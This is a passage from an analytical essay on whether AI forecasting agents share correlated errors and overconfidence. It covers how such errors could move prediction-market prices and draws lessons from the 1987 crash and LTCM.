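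The benchmark's own mistakes also enter both gaps. If the market is typically off by five points and each model independently by ten, the gaps will have a false correlation of 0.2. That is much lower than 0.96, but a poor benchmark can still create the false correlation it is meant to remove. The résumé test by Kim and colleagues has this weakness. It compared 20 models' ratings of job applicants with human ratings and found a correlation of about 0.65 between the gaps, but any odd judgment by the human rater would push all the gaps in the same direction.

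Market prices are good but imperfect benchmarks on heavily traded questions. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that the market was more accurate than its AI system on such questions. The best blend of the two still gave the AI about a third of the weight, so the price left out some useful information. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared the size of the market's errors with those of ten models and found only low to moderate correlations, from 0.19 to 0.41. The models did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, so the benchmark is weakest on close questions.

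This method will also become less reliable as AI trading grows. Once AI forecasters supply much of the money in a market, the price will include their shared mistakes, so comparing their forecasts with the price will no longer reveal those mistakes.

Stock recommendations have a similar problem. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously recommended buying 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% of the time after a fall in the market. Zhang calculated an error correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

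When three models all recommend "buy", they will be right or wrong together, because the stock either rises or falls. The 0.96 correlation therefore mostly reflects how often they agreed. Zhang also left out "hold" recommendations, which hides some disagreement. More than a quarter of DeepSeek's calls were "sell", but it hardly ever recommended selling when both other models had also made a call. For a market, the unanimity may matter more than the correlation, since three "buy" recommendations can lead to three buy orders whether or not the recommendations are mistaken.

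### Are newer models more varied?

One way to measure variety among forecasters, without knowing the outcome, is to calculate the variance of their forecasts. When forecasters average their probabilities, the squared error of the average equals their mean squared error minus this variance. For forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%, the variance is 0.0067, so the Brier score of the average forecast is 0.0067 better than the forecasters' mean score, whatever the outcome.

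Some recent models add more variety to a group of forecasts than others. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, gave five models the same research notes on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, even though they come from three different companies, one of them Chinese. The forecasts of Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained on forecasting questions differed more from the rest.

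The researchers then searched for the best team of five forecasts, allowing several from the same model. The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Grok was only the third most accurate model by itself, but removing it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The differences are small and based on 113 questions, but they suggest that a developer can make a model both accurate and unusual by training it differently.

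Douven found further evidence that the models make usefully different mistakes. A formula combined forecasts from 15 models, using weights learned from past questions. On 94 questions that closed after all the models' training data ended, the combined forecasts beat simple averages and every single model, which no weighting could have achieved if the models had all made the same mistakes.

### Have the models' mistakes spread to people?

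Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' mistakes, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. To see whether the crowd had moved towards the models' later forecasts, Spiro compared its forecast just before November 2022 with its first forecast after February 1, 2023.

The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but those forecasts were also often closer to the truth than the crowd's old ones, and the crowd would have moved towards the truth anyway. After Spiro allowed for this, the crowd moved only about 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points separating them, which could easily be due to chance.

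The test had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, and Spiro estimates that a good test would need about 500 questions. It also covers only the first months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters can have relied on it, and it uses models that came out later. The Metaculus crowd was much more accurate than the models, so its members had little reason to copy them. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the result about how people use AI advice today.

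In a third study, Spiro compared where people and models were too optimistic across five topics, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training data, and that forecasters may later have corrected for them.

Five topics are too few to support either conclusion. The later figure for technology, for instance, rests on eight questions, and the change was not statistically significant. Luck also affects this comparison, because if several expected inventions happen to arrive late, both the people and the models that predicted them will look too optimistic.

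### Alike by default, or on purpose?

AI agents might act alike because they work in similar ways, or because each one gains from matching the others. The difference matters in markets, where traders sometimes profit by going against the crowd and sometimes by selling when others sell.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, separated the two with a simple game. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a color or a disease. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second earned a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, and a third for giving a different one.

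| Pairing | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer. By default, the models matched much more often than people did, and they changed their answers when the reward changed. But copies of one model still matched 27% of the time when they were rewarded for differing. Their written reasoning often described the right strategy, which was to pick something obscure, but two copies tended to think of the same obscure thing.

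Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy reduced matching by only about two percentage points. Having the models imitate people of different ages and occupations made their answers somewhat more varied, but they still matched more often than people did. But when the researchers had a model list up to 100 answers and then choose one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time.

Naming a city is very different from pricing a contract, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the experiment tests the common reassurance that AI traders will disagree if they can profit from it. Rewarding the models for giving different answers made their answers less similar, but some similarity remained. The models could also match each other's answers without exchanging messages when rewarded for it.

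### Does different evidence help?

Human traders differ partly because they know different things. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried to give AI agents the same advantage. They collected up to 20 documents for each of 250 questions from Polymarket. Three agents running on the same model all read the most relevant half. The researchers split the other half among the agents, giving each three or four documents that the others did not have. After making their first forecasts, the agents exchanged arguments and the documents behind them, then forecast again.

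Let w be the weight of the shared documents in an agent's error. If the errors from shared and private documents are independent, with variances S and P, then

r = w²S / (w²S + (1 − w)²P)

With equal variances and w = 0.5, the correlation is 0.5. But about three quarters of what each agent read was shared. If every document adds an equal and independent error, and each agent averages what it reads, the correlation is 0.75. Three agents are then worth 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 1 if they all read the same documents.

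The average of the three agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.165 when the evidence was divided among them, and 0.182 when every agent read all of it and also saw the others' probabilities. On a second set of 231 questions, the scores were 0.221 and 0.243. When the agents had identical evidence, one round of discussion removed about three quarters of their disagreement, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. With divided evidence, their errors were still correlated, but less so. Li and colleagues measured these errors against outcomes, so luck inflates both correlations but can't explain the difference between them.

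Giving agents different evidence therefore does reduce correlation, but part of the improvement came from how they communicated. When the researchers gave all three agents the same documents and let them exchange arguments but not probabilities, the score on the Polymarket questions was also 0.165. Dividing the evidence made no difference on those questions, though it still helped on the second set. Agents' forecasts seem to become more alike when they see each other's probabilities, and every trader in a market constantly sees a similar number in the price.

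One question was whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say "nervous" on a television show. Two agents put the chance at about 70% because she had used the word in an interview. The third said 22% because any particular word is unlikely to come up in one short appearance. After the exchange, all three forecasts were below 30%, and Carpenter did not say the word. When all the agents had the same evidence, the group's forecast stayed at 68%. But two agents cited the interview before the exchange, so it must have been among the documents that all three had read. The third agent had interpreted it differently, possibly by luck.

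Traders in a real market have to find their own information. A fund with its own shipping data or weather models can give its agent information that others lack. But if thousands of small investors have their agents search the web for information about the same contract, the agents will probably find much the same articles, and their forecasts may be similar even if they use different models.

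## How does shared overconfidence move a price, and who corrects it?

AI forecasters that make similar forecasts can move a price far if they are overconfident, because traders usually bet more when they are more confident. Tests on real market questions have found a lot of overconfidence, though the amount depends on the model, the prompt and whether the model is given the market price. In theory, overconfident traders lose money to better-informed ones until they hardly affect the price, but this can take a long time and sometimes doesn't happen.

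### How overconfident are AI forecasters?

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average forecast in each band with how often the events happened. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band. A forecaster who always gives an 80% chance to events that happen 70% of the time has an error of 0.10.

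*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced a test called KalshiBench. Five models without access to news answered 300 Kalshi questions that closed after October 1, 2025. When the models were more than 90% confident in an answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong 15% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 21%, GPT-5.2 28%, Kimi K2 31% and Qwen3-235B 32%. A well-calibrated forecaster would have been wrong less than 10% of the time.

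Nel also reports expected calibration errors ranging from 0.12 for Claude to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but the higher errors are probably wrong. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to only 69 questions but gave a probability above 50% for 299. It apparently gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the scoring treated "no, 90" as a 90% chance of "yes". The other models except Claude show signs of the same problem. Claude's probabilities seem unaffected, and they show overconfidence at both ends of the scale. Events it put at about 5% happened 19% of the time, and events it put at about 95% happened 70% of the time, although these bands held only 36 and 20 questions respectively.

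Models look much better calibrated when they can see the market price. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) report calibration errors of 0.011 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.013 for GPT-5.2, and 0.100 for the older DeepSeek R1. The prompts included market data, and a model can be well calibrated just by repeating a well-calibrated price. Gemini 3 stayed within five percentage points of the price in 81% of its forecasts.

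A trader who agrees with the price has no reason to trade, so a model affects the market mainly when it disagrees with the price. For seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of bets that would have won fell from over 50% when the model's forecast was close to the price to below 30% when it was 50 points away. That is roughly what you'd expect if the price was right and the forecasts added no information. Betting on GPT-5.2's forecasts would have lost 4.4% of the money staked, even though its calibration error was very low.

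Newer models did better. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro were slightly more accurate than the market, although they too could see its price. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested agents that could search for news but not open prediction-market sites. The leading agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, matched the market's accuracy on 54 questions linked to Polymarket.

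On about a quarter of the 287 questions in that test, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. Even a well-calibrated forecaster who always says 75% would be on the wrong side of 50% a quarter of the time. But some of the causes could easily affect many agents at once, such as following a public consensus that proved wrong or trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements.

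### Some systems are too cautious

*AIA Forecaster* found the opposite problem, underconfidence. Its models might give 60% to an event with a true chance of 85%, which the paper attributes to training that rewards answers people like. It corrected this with Platt scaling, which here multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant, √3. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, and one of 90% becomes 98%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same correction to averages of AI forecasts and made them less accurate, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

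Both the prompt and the topic affect whether a model is overconfident. According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), most models were overconfident, but when the prompt asked for the forecast as a story, two Claude Sonnet models became far too cautious, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that one model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions about economic data.

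Models can share caution as well as overconfidence. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked four Claude models to forecast Polymarket questions without search. The models gave similar, hedged forecasts. Their Brier scores, 0.183 to 0.192, were only slightly better than the 0.216 from forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" for every question.

Developers can remove much of a model's average miscalibration with little effort. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034, below the human comparison group's 0.055. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) cut a small open model's error from 0.185 to 0.128 by training it on about 2,100 questions. But a correction that suits political questions may be wrong for economic ones, and a model well calibrated on average can still be badly wrong on a particular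 set of contracts.

### From confidence to price

The more money traders stake on a mistaken belief, the further it moves the price. The standard rule for choosing a stake is Kelly betting, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956. A Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth, which gives it the highest expected growth rate over many bets.

Suppose a trader believes that an event has probability p and a "yes" contract costs q. If p is above q, the trader stakes this fraction of their money on "yes":

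(p − q) / (1 − q)

If a trader's probability p is below the price q, they stake a fraction (q − p)/q of their money on "no". At a price of 60 cents, a trader who believes the probability is 70% stakes a quarter of their money on "yes", and one who believes it is 90% stakes three quarters.

A trader with wealth w therefore buys w(p − q)/(q(1 − q)) shares, where a negative number means "no" shares. Every "yes" share needs a matching "no" share, so these amounts must add up to zero across all traders. The price that makes them do so is

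q = Σ w_i p_i / Σ w_i

This is the money-weighted average belief that Wolfers and Zitzewitz derived in 2006. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) then worked out what happens over many questions. Both results assume that no trader is large enough to consider their own effect on the price.

Suppose AI agents hold $60 of every $100 in a market and believe an event has a 90% chance of happening. The other traders hold the remaining $40 and correctly believe the chance is 60%. The price is the average of the two beliefs weighted by money, 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60, or 78 cents, which is 18 cents too high. The AI agents stake $32.73 on the event and the others stake $9.23 against it, so each side gets about 42 shares. These figures are the same whether the $60 belongs to one agent or to a thousand agents with the same belief.

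### How losses shrink the error

If the event happens, the AI agents end up with $69.23 and the others with $30.77. If it doesn't, the AI agents have only $27.27 and the others have $72.73. The ratio of AI money to other money is therefore multiplied by 1.5 (0.90/0.60) after a "yes" and by 0.25 (0.10/0.40) after a "no". The AI agents win more often than they lose, but each loss costs them far more than a win earns. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is

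0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.25 ≈ −0.31

After ten independent questions of the same kind, the ratio typically falls from 1.5 to about 0.067. The AI agents then hold about 6% of the money, and the price of the next contract is about 62 cents. Luck makes a large difference, however:

| "Yes" outcomes in ten questions | Chance | AI share of money afterwards | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 37% | about 1% or less | 60 cents |
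| 6 | 25% | 6% | 62 cents |
| 7 | 21% | 29% | 69 cents |
| 8 | 12% | 71% | 81 cents |
| 9 or 10 | 5% | 94% or more | 88 cents or more |

About one time in six, the AI agents finish with a larger share than they started with, and the price gets worse.

Beygelzimer and colleagues proved a limit on the damage, measured in log loss. A forecast's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Over any number of questions, the market's total log loss can exceed that of any one trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. If we treat the informed traders as one trader with 40% of the money, the limit is about 0.92. At its starting price of 78 cents, the market's log loss is about 0.08 higher per question than theirs, so the limit equals the extra loss from about 11 questions with that original error.

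Small errors last much longer. If the AI agents believe 70% instead of 90%, the price starts at 66 cents and the logarithm of the wealth ratio falls by 0.023 per question, so the AI share takes about 138 questions to fall to 6%. Shared caution also lasts longer than the overconfidence in the main example. If AI agents with 60% of the money forecast 60% when the true chance is 85%, the price is 70 cents instead of 85, and they lose influence about half as fast.

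The AI agents' losses improve the price only if other traders have more accurate beliefs. Suppose the other traders wrongly put the probability at 20%. The price is then 62 cents, which is almost exactly right because the two groups' errors nearly cancel. But the AI agents are less wrong on the logarithmic measure, so they gradually win the other traders' money and the price rises towards 90 cents.

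Some AI agents have lost real money in this way. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days. The accounts lost between 16.0% and 30.8%, and 22.6% on average. The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, where they started trading later. Part of the losses may reflect trading costs, since the researchers valued each position at what an immediate sale would bring.

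An account that lost 22.6% every 57 days would take about 17 months to lose 90% of its money. By then its owner would probably have switched to a newer model, which might have different errors.

### When losses don't correct the price

In the main example, the AI agents lose an average of $7.55 per question. If their owners deposit that amount again each time and the winners withdraw their profits, the price stays near 78 cents for as long as the deposits last. This would be expensive, but a smaller error costs much less to sustain. When the agents estimate the probability at 70%, they lose only about 64 cents per question, which their owners might not notice.

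Late settlement also slows the correction, because traders usually keep their money in a position until the event is decided. Ten of Kalshi's 15-minute Bitcoin contracts, run one after another, finish in two and a half hours, while ten US presidential elections span 36 years.

The correction is also much weaker when the same error affects many open questions at once. Suppose ten questions are open together and each group of traders splits its money equally among them. All ten prices are 78 cents. If six events happen and four do not, the AI agents end up with about 52% of the money, not 6%, because they placed all ten bets before any loss could reduce their stakes. The next price is still about 76 cents. If the ten contracts all depend on one event, such as an election, they correct the price no more than a single question would.

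An agent that trades on several subjects from one account can use profits on one to cover losses on another. Li, Li and Cong found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.129 on weather questions and 0.229 on geopolitics, although the geopolitics score comes from only 34 questions. An agent that makes money on weather can therefore keep distorting prices in geopolitics.

Real traders also don't have to follow the Kelly rule. Zhang and colleagues didn't let their agents put more than 15% of an account into one market. Such a cap would reduce the starting price in the main example from 78 to about 67 cents. It would also slow the AI agents' losses, so the pricing error would be smaller but last longer.

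Betting the full Kelly amount treats the forecast as true, so an overconfident forecast leads to an oversized stake, which can be disastrous for the trader. Kelly betting wiped out many of the models' accounts in simulations by Gu and colleagues. The simulations exaggerate the danger, because their formula could call for stakes larger than the whole account, which a correct Kelly bet on an event contract never does.

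### Why informed traders may not step in

If the true chance is 60%, a "no" contract is worth 40 cents. When the price of "yes" is 78 cents, "no" costs 22 cents, so an informed trader can expect to make 82% by buying it, and outsiders should want to join in. But Kelly bettors stake a smaller share of their money as the pricing error shrinks. At 62 cents, an informed Kelly bettor stakes only about 3%. To bring the price down to 62 cents against $60 of AI money, informed Kelly bettors need $840, or 14 times as much.

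Professional traders may also be investing other people's money. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that clients judge a fund manager by recent results, so they withdraw money just when a mispricing has grown and the opportunity is best. Suppose a fund buys "no" at 22 cents and more AI money then pushes "yes" to 85 cents. The fund's contracts are now worth 15 cents each, a loss of 32%. If clients withdraw, the manager has to sell, which pushes the price further from the true probability.

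Holding the contract until it settles may not satisfy clients either. The event happens 60% of the time, so the fund usually loses its entire stake even though it was right about the price. It has a 22% chance of losing three such bets in a row, and clients can't easily tell whether the manager was unlucky or unskilled.

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann, 1990) describes a related risk. Noise traders trade on mistaken beliefs as if those beliefs were information. Their beliefs may become more extreme before they become more accurate, so anyone who has to sell soon takes a risk by betting against them. Informed traders therefore bet less, and the price can stay wrong even when they know it is.

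This argument is stronger for shares than for event contracts, because someone who has paid in full for an event contract can wait for it to settle. But AI agents could add a new version of the risk. If a model provider releases an update, thousands of agents may change their beliefs on the same day, in a direction that an informed trader could not predict.

Sometimes almost no one knows enough to correct a price. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 6,150 markets on Manifold in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The answer was "yes" 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. The excess optimism appeared within a day of trading, even when the person asking never traded.

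The correction came late, much of it from the one person who knew how the draft was going. Their orders accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the outcome, compared with 9% for people who created markets on outside events. An error that AI agents share about public events should be easier to correct, because many more people can find the relevant facts.

### Can overconfident traders survive?

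De Long and colleagues also showed that noise traders can earn more on average than informed ones. Noise traders who are too optimistic about risky shares hold more of them, and those shares usually pay a higher average return to compensate for the risk. Event contracts offer no such general reward for taking risk, because one side's gain, before fees, is the other side's loss.

In *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (1997), Albert Kyle and F. Albert Wang found another way that overconfidence can increase a trader's profit. When two informed traders compete, each knows that buying more will raise the price. If one is overconfident and known to trade aggressively, the other does better by trading less. The overconfident trader can then earn more than a rational one would have.

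In a simplified version, a contract is worth 12 cents more than its price, and every 100 shares bought raises the price that two traders both pay by one cent. If both are rational and know the contract's value, each buys 400 shares, the price rises by 8 cents, and each makes $16. If one of them instead thinks the contract is worth 15 cents more than its starting price, that trader buys 600 shares and the rational rival cuts back to 300. The price then rises by 9 cents, so the overconfident trader makes $18 and the rival makes $9.

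If both traders are overconfident, each buys 500 shares and makes only $10. With more overconfident traders, the advantage disappears. If nine traders all think the contract is worth 15 cents more than its starting price, each buys 150 shares. Together they raise the price by 13.5 cents, which takes it above the contract's true value, and each loses $2.25. Kyle and Wang's result gives little reason to expect a large group of AI agents with the same overconfidence to prosper.

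In their theory, overconfidence can also make prices more accurate. With two rational traders, the price stops 4 cents short of the true value, but with two overconfident traders it stops 2 cents short. The harm in this example comes from too many traders acting on the same exaggerated belief.

### Do mistaken trades attract correction?

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued optimistically in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that a manipulator may make a price more accurate. Pushing the price away from the truth lets anyone who knows better profit by trading against the manipulator, which gives other people a reason to gather information and trade. The argument also applies to an AI agent that overpays by mistake, since informed traders can profit from a bad trade whatever the reason for it.

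Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how quickly traders correct a mistaken price. For each of 817 Manifold markets, they randomly chose whether to push the price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or leave it alone. Because the pushes were random, they carried no information about the events, so any lasting gap between the groups meant that traders had not fully reversed them.

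The gap between the "up" and "down" groups shrank from 10 points to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Bots that look for mispricing do much of the trading on Manifold, but they did not remove the gap.

Prices corrected faster in markets with many traders, reversing 33% of the change within a week, compared with 17% in markets with few. An outside forecast also gives traders a way to tell that a price is wrong. Where Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, prices reversed 47% of the change, compared with 23% elsewhere, although that difference could be due to chance.

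Low stakes probably explain part of the result. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost them more than $2 to move. When a $2 trade shifts a price from 50% to 55%, the expected profit from moving it back is about 10 cents. Manifold's users also could give their play money to charity but not cash it out. But a smaller follow-up on 110 markets, with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results over about a week.

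Hanson and Oprea's argument holds only if traders can profit enough from correcting a price to pay for the work, and few of these markets offered that much. Busy contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket offer much more. Some corrections in the older evidence were also quicker. When the economist Colin Camerer placed bets at racetracks and then canceled them, their effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes.

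Trades by overconfident AI agents differ from random trades in two relevant ways. If the agents keep making the same mistake, other traders can learn the pattern and profit from it, which strengthens Hanson and Oprea's argument. But the agents may also keep buying after someone corrects the price, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi pushed each price only once.

### When traders treat the price as evidence

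Traders correct a price only if they trust their own information more than they trust the price. In simulations by Rasooly and Rozzi, 11 traders who did not treat the price as evidence reversed about 40% of a mistaken price move. When the traders fully adopted the price as their belief, they reversed none of it.

The same thing happens in the Kelly model. Suppose the informed traders average their own estimate of 60% with the market price, because they think the other side may know something. The AI agents ignore the price and keep their estimate of 90%. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that giving the price half the weight is equivalent to staking half the full Kelly amount. Cautious bettors commonly stake only part of that amount.

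| Weight informed traders give the price | Price if AI agents hold 60% of the money | Price if AI agents hold 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 cents | 63 cents |
| 50% | 83 cents | 65 cents |
| 80% | 86 cents | 71 cents |
| 100% | 90 cents | 90 cents |

In the last row, the informed traders stop betting, so the AI agents set the price alone, even with a tenth of the money. A small group of overconfident traders can therefore have a large effect on the price when everyone else defers to the market.

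In the early 1990s, economists studied an extreme form of this deference, which they called an information cascade. Suppose people choose between two options one after another. Each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier people chose but not their hints. If the first two choose the same option, the third should copy them even with a hint that points the other way, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after the third person is in the same position. The later choices therefore reveal no new information, and a long line of people can all be relying on two hints.

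The first two hints are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. When they disagree, the process effectively starts again with the next two people. The group therefore settles on the wrong option about 16% of the time (0.09/0.58), however many people join the line. If 100 people instead voted on their own hints without seeing each other's choices, the majority would almost never be wrong.

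Market prices make a complete cascade less likely. Buying becomes less attractive as the price rises, so someone with a contrary hint has more reason to act on it. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed in 1998 that, in a simple market where the price always reflects what past trades revealed, traders keep acting on their own information and no cascade forms. This result holds only if the price correctly accounts for how much each trade revealed. If dealers treat 1,000 orders from copies of one model as 1,000 separate opinions, the price will move too far.

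AI agents could mistake a report of the market price for independent evidence. Suppose some agents push a contract to 78 cents and a news site reports a 78% chance, citing the market. Other agents then find the article during a web search, see the same number on the exchange, and count the two as separate evidence. They buy, which pushes the price up further, and the next article reports a higher number.

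The models that Gu and colleagues tested usually stayed close to the market price, which suggests that many AI forecasters already rely on it heavily. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), an earlier report on the same benchmark, likewise attributes most models' agreement with the market to the market data in their prompts. An agent that copies the price has no reason to trade, so it does no immediate harm but also doesn't correct mistakes in the price. A developer can reduce this dependence by having the agent record a forecast before it sees the price and by keeping articles that quote the price out of its search results.

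## What happened when many funds held the same strategy?

Traders who hold the same positions can drive a price down together, even if each had good reasons for buying. In October 1987, the summer of 1998 and August 2007, initial losses led many funds to sell the same assets at once, which caused further losses. None of these funds used language models, but the three crises show how similar trading can amplify losses when funds use borrowed money or automatic selling rules.

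### October 1987: a formula that sold as prices fell

Between October 13 and October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 31%, with most of the drop coming on Monday, October 19, when it fell 22.6%. US shares lost about $1 trillion in value. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up to investigate, blamed much of the fall on portfolio insurance.

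Portfolio insurance was a formula for moving an investor's money out of shares as the market fell and back into shares as it rose. A typical version required a fund to sell more than 20% of its shares after a 10% fall in the market. Most funds did this by selling index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because that was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of separate shares. By October 1987, funds were managing $60 billion to $90 billion of shares this way, more than four times the amount at the start of the year. Pension funds that adopted portfolio insurance had typically bought extra shares during the boom because they expected the formula to get them out in time.

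On October 14 the government reported a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, which pushed up interest rates. The same day, members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday the market was down 10%. The funds' formulas required them to have sold at least $12 billion of shares by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

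Portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of futures that Monday, more than 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's floor traders. Futures prices dropped well below the value of the underlying shares. Arbitrage traders bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which pushed share prices down too. Three insurers also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly.

These sales were only about 14% of the $41 billion traded in the two markets that day, but they were unusually one-sided. In the task force's figures for large traders, portfolio insurers sold $5.8 billion of shares and futures and bought $0.6 billion, while hedge funds and other short-term traders sold $4.3 billion and bought $5.8 billion. But some of these short-term traders had made things worse on the days before. They could work out that the insurers still had billions to sell, so they sold first, hoping to buy back at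 a lower price.

On Tuesday morning the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with money. Prices jumped, but the insurers kept selling, and futures fell 27% between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. The Chicago exchange then halted futures trading for 50 minutes. The Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes, but lost almost 100 points in the half hour after trading resumed. The slide ended that afternoon as large companies announced plans to buy back their own shares. By evening, companies had promised more than $6 billion of purchases.

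The CFTC (1988) doubted that this feedback explained the crash. It argued that selling by portfolio insurers and arbitrage traders could cause at most a brief, limited adjustment between futures and share prices, in response to a wider change in what investors would pay for shares. Later prices allow a rough check. The Dow fell from about 2,507 to 1,738 and soon settled between 1,900 and 2,000, regaining between a fifth and a third of the loss. The recovered part looks like the effect of forced selling. The larger, lasting part fits the CFTC's view better, although some of it may have reversed an earlier rise that portfolio insurance had encouraged.

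### 1998: Long-Term Capital Management and its imitators

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a Connecticut hedge fund, looked for pairs of similar assets whose prices had drifted apart. It bought the cheaper one and sold the other short, which means selling a borrowed asset, hoping to buy it back for less. Royal Dutch and Shell, for example, split a single group's income 60:40, but their share prices often did not match that split. LTCM bought Shell and shorted Royal Dutch, so that a fall in the price of oil would affect both sides about equally.

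The price gaps were small, so LTCM borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, says the fund had more than $125 billion of assets in August 1998. Its own capital had been $4.8 billion that January.

The sociologist MacKenzie argues in *Arbitrage* that borrowing made LTCM vulnerable but does not explain why so many different trades went wrong at once. The five largest investment banks' assets averaged 27 times their capital, about the same ratio as LTCM's in early 1998. MacKenzie attributes the simultaneous losses to other firms having copied LTCM. Managers asked their traders why they could not earn as much as LTCM, and a new fund raised $700 million in a month from investors whom LTCM had turned away.

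LTCM tried to hide its positions by using different firms for the two halves of a trade, but someone who saw one half could often guess the other. Some firms had earlier copied the models of LTCM's future founders without seeing them. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs in the 1980s, told MacKenzie that less experienced traders watched what the future founders bought at Salomon Brothers, then adjusted their own models until the same purchases looked attractive.

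As a result, many firms held overlapping trades, and LTCM's risk estimates did not fully allow for this. Past returns on its trades had correlations of about 0.1 or less, and LTCM assumed about 0.3 to be safe. The formula for the effective number of forecasters also applies to trades of equal size and risk. A large number of trades with a correlation of 0.1 spreads risk about as well as 10 independent trades, and with a correlation of 0.3 about as well as three. If the same firms hold all the trades and have to sell them together, the correlation can rise towards 1 and the benefit of having many trades disappears.

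On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world moved into the safest and most easily traded assets, which LTCM and its imitators had often sold short. In MacKenzie's account, firms with losses in Russia also sold other holdings to satisfy their lenders, which moved prices against everyone else with the same trades.

LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August, which left $2.3 billion of capital to support more than $125 billion of assets. Its ratio of assets to capital had risen to about 54 to 1, mainly because of the losses. The firms on the other side of its trades then demanded as much collateral as they could get, in many cases by valuing the trades at the low prices a hurried sale would bring. LTCM could not raise the money by selling because its positions were so large that a sale would have pushed prices further against it.

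By September 21 the fund was at risk of defaulting within days. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose between $3 billion and $5 billion if the fund defaulted. On September 23, at talks hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 14 firms agreed to rescue it. They put in about $3.6 billion and took 90% of the fund.

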